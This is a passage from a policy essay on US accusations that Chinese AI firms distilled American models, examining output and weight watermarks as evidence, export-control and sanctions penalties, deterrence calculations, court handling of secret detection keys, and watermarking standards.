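Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In that time, Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers for a last round of fine-tuning, which can improve a model considerably, but it could hardly have built most of Kimi K3's abilities on them. Earlier Claude models had been available for longer, but Kratsios's claim was about Fable 5.

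Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and attributed that performance to original improvements in the model's architecture. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can improve a model's architecture and still train it on a rival's answers.

### What Bessent meant by "watermarks"

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models on many of the Chinese models". In the remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'*, he did not explain what he meant by watermarks or say who had found them.

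MeriTalk reports that he was describing distillation, so he probably did not mean weight watermarks. Finding those would suggest that Chinese companies had copied American weights files, which is a much more serious accusation.

He could have meant output watermarks. Gemini's text had carried one for about two years, and the agencies later listed Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. But he cannot have meant Anthropic's mark, which the company announced more than three weeks after he spoke. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was still working to add the mark to its older models. American developers may also have used marks that they never disclosed.

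Bessent may instead have been using the word loosely for any telltale sign, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude. PetaPixel compared his claim to the Getty Images logo that an image generator reproduced in its pictures. In the same interview, Bessent said that Chinese companies had made "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models, which sounds like a figure from traffic logs. The loose meaning seems most likely, but the interview doesn't make clear which he meant.

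No test supporting the claim appears to be public. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which mark the examiners looked for, which models they tested, and how often the mark also appeared in unrelated models.

About two days after the interview, Bessent repeated his threat of sanctions in a post on X, where he referred to covert distillation on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes the post.

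### The September advisory and the replies

In an advisory published on 8 September, the three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They counted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Bessent's count of "hits" was far higher, but he may have been counting something else.

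According to Help Net Security, the agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to help train its R1 and V3 models, and that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of the data.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation itself as a legitimate and useful technique. They object to the scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Logs could support those charges without any watermark, because the breach lies in how the answers were obtained. Showing how much the answers improved a particular model is harder, and even a perfect watermark would not measure it.

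China's commerce ministry had already answered the July accusations in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The claim that distillation is widespread is easier to defend, as the example of Inkling shows, but it does not answer the charge about disguised accounts.

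After the advisory, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. Shepard reported that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

American companies are also divided. Earlier in July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it ironic that developers claim a right to train on public data and then restrict distillation of their own models.

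Google could now test part of the case against Moonshot by using its SynthID key to look for traces of Gemini's text in Kimi K3's weights. Because those weights are public, Google would be far more likely to find any traces than if it could test the model only through a chat service. A watermark test could not settle Kratsios's claim, because Fable 5 did not yet carry Anthropic's watermark when Moonshot allegedly copied it.

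## Whether penalties give a watermark force

If Google found traces of Gemini's text in Kimi K3, a court or an agency would have to decide that somebody had broken a law before Moonshot owed a fine. The same decision would be needed before anyone was penalized over a watermark in stolen weights, so the watermark's value depends partly on what the law lets officials do with a match.

### Three legal uses of a mark

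BIS could require a watermark as a condition of an export licence. A developer storing weights in Frankfurt, for example, would have to put a distinct mark in that copy and keep a dated record of the key. The condition would have legal force because ECRA's penalty section, the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, makes it unlawful to violate a licence. BIS has attached conditions about weights to other exports, as when it made cloud companies in China promise not to transfer weights trained on American chips. But no published BIS rule appears to require marked weights. Since the repeal of November 2026, most exports of closed weights have not needed a licence, so BIS usually has no licence to attach the condition to.

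The law could also punish people for removing a mark. Since 1998, American copyright law has banned people from removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or an identifying number, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and someone who does it wilfully for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offence.

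It is doubtful whether this protects a weight watermark. Copyright requires a human author, but training software sets the numbers in a weights file. A court might also decide that a secret signal is not the kind of information Congress meant to protect.

ECRA has no offence of removing a watermark, but it prohibits any action taken with intent to evade the export regulations. It also prohibits concealing an item while knowing of a violation connected with it. A smuggler who removed the mark from controlled weights to hide their origin could break both rules. Neither rule would cover an engineer who damaged the mark by compressing a lawful copy. Any new offence would need a similar distinction between deliberate removal and incidental damage, because ordinary fine-tuning can also damage a mark.

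Prosecutors can already use a weight watermark as evidence of an illegal transfer, since they don't need a special law to call an expert witness. No export case is publicly known to have relied on one.

### Fines, prison and lost licences

ECRA's criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully, which roughly means knowing their conduct is illegal. Its civil penalties do not require proof of intent. For each violation, BIS can impose a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and the eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* now puts it at $374,474.

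The government normally raises these sums every year. It could not in 2026 because a shutdown had stopped it from publishing the price data it needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1705. Penalties* sets out separate penalties for people who break sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). These penalties closely resemble ECRA's.

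| Penalty | Maximum | Does the government have to prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA, criminal | $1 million fine, 20 years in prison, forfeiture of proceeds | Yes |
| ECRA, civil | $374,474 or twice the transaction | No |
| IEEPA, criminal | $1 million fine, 20 years in prison | Yes |
| IEEPA, civil | $377,700 or twice the transaction | No |

Under ECRA, BIS can also revoke a violator's licences and forbid it to export. After a criminal conviction, BIS can bar the violator from exporting for up to ten years and extend the bar to related companies. A cloud provider with data centres in several countries might fear losing the right to export more than a fine.

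Limiting fines to twice the value of the transaction works well when a company sells something. If a developer illegally sold weights for $50 million, BIS could fine it up to $100 million. But if an employee copied the same file without payment, there would be no price to double. The limit might then be $374,474 for each violation, unless BIS could justify valuing the file in some other way, such as by the cost of training the model.

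### What exporters have paid

The closest precedent for a weights case involves Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design tools. Its Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List that it dealt with under the name Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* values these sales and loans of hardware, software and technology at about $45.3 million.

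Some of the exports were downloads. University staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals, and three other customers kept downloading after BIS put them on the Entity List. BIS charged Cadence over those three customers' downloads even though they never received the licence keys needed to use most of the software. A developer could violate a control on weights just as easily by leaving a download link open to a prohibited customer.

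BIS also charged Cadence with transferring the university's software to Phytium, a related Chinese chip designer, when Cadence had reason to know that the original export was illegal. BIS brought this charge under a prohibition that could also apply to the second or third holder of smuggled weights.

Investigators did not need a watermark in the Cadence case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Some contracts listed the university as the place of work, and Cadence admitted what it had sent and who had received it.

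The company agreed in July 2025 to pay nearly $118 million in the criminal case. This figure matches a forfeiture of the full value of the exports plus a fine of twice that value, less the 20% reduction that prosecutors allowed:

45.3 + 0.8 × (2 × 45.3) = $117.8 million

General federal sentencing law allows a fine of twice the gain from a crime, so ECRA's limit of $1 million did not cap Cadence's fine. BIS imposed a further penalty of $95 million. The two agencies credited some of each other's penalties, so Cadence had to pay more than $140 million in total, about three times the value of the exports.

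Violations can add up quickly even in smaller cases. In October 2026, BIS settled with Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, over 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reports that 54 of these were automatic updates to two customers on the Entity List. BIS counted each update as a separate export, so a developer that regularly sent new versions of its weights to a prohibited data centre could expect the same treatment. At $374,474 each, 66 violations could have cost Lambda $24.7 million. BIS set the penalty at $2 million and will waive it if the company complies with the settlement and commits no new violations for a year.

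BIS can also penalise foreign companies. The German manufacturer Robert Bosch paid about $36 million because two subsidiaries had sent foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The penalty was half the value of the exports. Bosch had reported the violations itself, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

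Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. BIS also made 1,786 checks on exports after shipment in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. An official who visits a data centre can count the servers but cannot tell by looking at them whether someone has copied a file.

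### Blacklists and H.R. 8283

A foreign company with no assets in the United States can ignore an American fine, but it may still want American goods. BIS can put it on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can send it. Mondaq reports that BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies between the second and fourth quarters of 2025.

Listing an organization does not always stop others from supplying it. Cadence's subsidiary kept supplying the military university for five years after BIS listed the university. Listing also does not take back what an organization already has. BIS listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later.

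Sanctions can go further by freezing a company's American property and prohibiting Americans from dealing with it. The State Department has imposed sanctions on the Chinese company that Linwei Ding founded, so it does not always need a new law to respond to stolen AI technology.

Congress is considering a bill specifically about distillation. H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that have carried out "model extraction attacks". The department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their property. If a company carried out a later attack, a committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add it to the Entity List.

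As introduced, the bill defines an attack as unauthorised querying of a closed model to build or improve another one. Querying counts if it involves fake accounts, evades access controls or breaks terms of use that forbid training on the answers. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, including whether they coincided with another model's development. The definition fits the accusations against Moonshot much better than the theft of a weights file, which requires no querying. The bill does not mention watermarks, though under it officials would assess the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting attacks.

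Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. A Senate bill with the same aim, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, went to the Banking Committee in August.

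The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect "very few additional people and entities" (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). That is an estimate for the federal budget, so it does not show how many companies the threat of sanctions would deter.

### When a penalty deters

A violator who cares only about money will obey the law if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. For a smuggled model, this means:

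chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of reaching the violator × penalty > gain

Each chance assumes that the previous steps have succeeded. The penalty includes any proceeds that the government takes back.

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone can gain $50 million by exporting a model illegally. Investigators have a 50% chance of noticing, a 90% chance of attributing the copy if it carries a good watermark, and a 5% chance of reaching a violator abroad. The chance of a penalty is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 2.25%, so the penalty has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.0225, or about $2.2 billion, to outweigh the gain. Without a good watermark, the chance of attribution might fall to 30%, and the penalty would have to exceed about $6.7 billion.

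The table compares this violator with a foreign company that does business in the United States and with a domestic company. Investigators have a 50% chance of reaching the foreign company and a 90% chance of reaching the domestic one.

| Violator | Attribution | Chance of a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, no American business | 30% | 0.75% | $6.7 billion |
| Foreign, no American business | 90% | 2.25% | $2.2 billion |
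| Foreign, with American business | 30% | 7.5% | $667 million |
| Foreign, with American business | 90% | 22.5% | $222 million |
| Domestic | 30% | 13.5% | $370 million |
| Domestic | 90% | 40.5% | $123 million |

Under existing law, an illegal sale worth $50 million could lead to penalties of roughly $250 million. BIS could impose a civil penalty of $100 million, and a criminal court could order a $100 million fine and forfeiture of the proceeds. The total would be lower if the agencies credited each other's penalties, as they did for Cadence.

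With that penalty, the domestic violator and the foreign company with American business would both expect to profit from breaking the law at 30% attribution, but to lose money at 90%. A better watermark makes no difference for the violator with no American business, because even with perfect attribution, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make breaking the law unprofitable. Doubling the chance of reaching that violator would help more, but it would lower the required penalty only to $1.1 billion.

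The watermark raises only the chance of attribution. It does not help investigators notice a secret transfer or arrest anyone. If they noticed only 10% of transfers, even the domestic violator would need to face a penalty of more than $617 million to be deterred.

CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that pending legislation could raise fines further. Higher fines would help deter companies that can pay them. An engineer cannot pay $123 million, so deterring one depends mostly on the threat of prison. Ding's sentence of just under a year, for stealing trade secrets, was far below the 20 years that ECRA allows.

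### How much proof each penalty needs

To convict someone of illegally exporting weights, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the file was a controlled model, that the defendant exported it without a required licence, and that the defendant acted wilfully. A watermark helps to identify the file, and if each recipient's copy has a different mark, it also narrows the list of suspects. It is not evidence of what the defendant knew about the law, which prosecutors would have to show from messages, compliance training records or attempts to hide the transfer.

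In a civil case, BIS must offer the company a hearing, but it only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, and it need not prove intent. Suppose a watermark traces a leaked file to a cloud provider in Frankfurt, and the access logs make it 70% likely that the provider's staff sent the file to China and 30% likely that an intruder took it. That could be enough for a civil penalty but not for a conviction.

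A watermark match might be enough to put a company on the Entity List even when it would be far too little to convict anyone. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to hold a hearing first.

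Low standards let the government act quickly on intelligence it cannot reveal, but they also let a mistaken test do serious damage before anyone outside the government could check it. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but worries that officials would rely on what AI companies told them without independently verifying it. She wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it names. She would also limit the bill to systematic extraction through deliberate account fraud, because companies write their own terms of use and change them often.

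The bill could also make the evidence harder to challenge by barring the State Department from disclosing a developer's confidential information without permission when it publishes its list. An accused company might then learn that a rival's logs or watermark test had been used as evidence against it without seeing either.

### Secret keys in court

A developer wants to keep its detection key secret from future thieves, but a defendant wants to know whether the test works. Federal defendants are generally entitled to see the results of scientific tests the prosecution plans to use, and the judge must find an expert's methods reliable before a jury hears about them.

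Courts have faced this conflict over other kinds of software. In *United States v. Michaud*, the FBI had used a flaw in a web browser to identify visitors to a child-abuse website, and it refused to show the defence all of its code. The judge excluded the evidence in 2016, and prosecutors dropped the case the next year to avoid revealing the code. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court let defence experts in a murder case examine the source code of a DNA-analysis program under an order that kept the code confidential.

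A similar order could work for a watermark key if the expert were trustworthy and the developer had other watermarks in reserve. It would be riskier if the defendant were a Chinese AI company whose own engineers wanted to examine the key.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* suggests ways to test a detector without revealing its key. An accredited auditor could submit samples and see only the results. The number of samples would be limited, because someone who can query a detector many times can work out how to evade it. A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, the developer could prove that the detector met a certified threshold.

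These methods would help a court, but a defendant could accept that the detector had used the certified threshold and still argue that the threshold was too low or that unrelated models would also match. The defence would need enough access to run its own tests on models of its choice.

The cases against Cadence, Lambda and Bosch all ended without a trial. A company that depends on American customers or suppliers may prefer to settle even if it doubts the evidence, so the first watermark cases might not show whether a court would accept the test.

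### Companies with something to lose

A licence condition would let BIS penalise a developer for a missing watermark without showing that anyone had smuggled the file. Suppose the developer's licence for its Frankfurt copy requires a mark that identifies the data centre. If an auditor runs the detector there and finds no mark, the developer has violated its licence. If a marked copy later turned up elsewhere, investigators would know whose logs to examine first.

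Cloud companies and licensees are good targets for such a rule because they are few, keep records, and want continued access to American chips and models. BIS could also make watermarks a condition of its chip licences, which would cover models that foreign companies trained on American hardware. Bosch's payment shows that the threat of penalties can work across borders, and American suppliers can face much larger sums. The equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over alleged re-exports to China, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials Over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

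Individual marks would also give companies a reason to report leaks. The Justice Department now declines to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A cloud company that knew a leaked copy could be traced to it would have more reason to come forward first. If it did, the mark would have helped detect the leak as well as trace it.

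### Thieves with nothing to lose

These penalties would not deter a foreign intelligence service. It does not need a licence, it may value the model far above its market price, and it can keep the stolen copy where nobody can test it for a watermark. The United States could impose sanctions on the country's companies, but the country may have decided that the model was worth the sanctions.

Someone who leaks a model anonymously is hard to punish, because the watermark may identify the company whose copy leaked but not the person who posted it. BIS could hold the company responsible even if it had not been careless. That would encourage companies to guard their copies better, but it might discourage some from hosting American models.

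A law against removing watermarks would do little to deter thieves. A thief willing to risk 20 years in prison for smuggling would hardly hesitate over a second offence. If the thief removed the mark completely, investigators would also have trouble proving the offence, because they would have to identify the model by its natural features and then find a record that the developer had marked that copy. The law would matter more to licensees, who might otherwise remove a mark because it made the model slightly less accurate.

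Heavier penalties also make mistakes more harmful. Since a student model can pick up a watermark from text on the web, and a rival can imitate one, officials could blacklist a company that had done nothing wrong. Suppliers and banks might drop it the same day, long before it could get the test repeated. A false accusation would also give real distillers an excuse to dismiss the evidence against them.

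### Laws that already require marks

The European Union, California and China already require marks on some AI outputs so that people know when a machine made them. None of the three requires a mark in the weights.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, and an amendment agreed in May gave systems already on the market until 2 December. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The Act exempts open-source models from some other duties but not from this one.

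California's law, SB 942, covers images, audio and video but not text, with a penalty of $5,000 a day for each violation. It is closer to a licence condition than the EU's law is. A developer that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the system's ability to mark outputs, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it. A similar rule for weights would make developers responsible for enforcing the mark against their own customers.

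Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft federal bill would override parts of that law for three years.

China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, prohibit using technical means to delete, alter or hide the required labels. American export law has no comparable ban on removing watermarks. But the Chinese ban protects labels on content, and would not stop anyone from removing the watermark from a stolen model.

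### Standards before penalties

A penalty for failing to use a "robust" watermark means little if nobody has defined robustness. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* notes that both the EU and California require marks to be robust or hard to remove only as far as technically feasible. The EU's code of practice does not name a marking technique, because no single technique yet meets all of the AI Act's requirements. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) reached the same conclusion after comparing methods for text against the Act's four criteria: reliability, interoperability, effectiveness and robustness.

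The same paper on standards reports a small test of four marking systems from Google and Meta, which shows how much the definition matters. The detectors recognised 9 of 10 original text and audio samples, but only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing or a different playback speed. They recognised all 10 original images and videos and 19 of 20 altered ones. Without an agreed test, a company could use one of the fragile systems and still claim to have complied.

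The paper therefore proposes technical standards, audits by independent laboratories, and penalties for companies that fail or refuse the audits. Governments can develop all three at the same time, but they cannot set a pass mark until the tests are agreed. The United States already does something similar for encryption products. Accredited private laboratories test them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validates the results, and the government enforces the standard through its own purchasing. Auditors should also vary their tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a standard laboratory test for years, until independent researchers measured their emissions on the road.

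A standard for watermarking weights would have to specify how much fine-tuning, pruning and compression a mark must survive, and how often the detector may match an unrelated model. BIS could write such a test into an individual licence without waiting for an international agreement. For example, it could require the detector to find 95% of marked copies after a set amount of fine-tuning, with a false-match rate below one in a million.

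A watermark for tracing smuggled weights has to identify the recipient. An export rule that required one would conflict with the paper's proposal to certify only marks that identify a model or its provider. The proposal is meant to protect privacy, and the paper says that marks identifying individual users need a separate legal basis. This is a smaller problem when the recipients are a dozen data centres than when they are thousands of private individuals.

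If two proposed bills both pass, officials could blacklist distillers before anyone has agreed on how to detect them. One, introduced in October 2026, would have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting distillation, but it sets no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The other, H.R. 8283, would give the State Department 180 days to identify the companies responsible.
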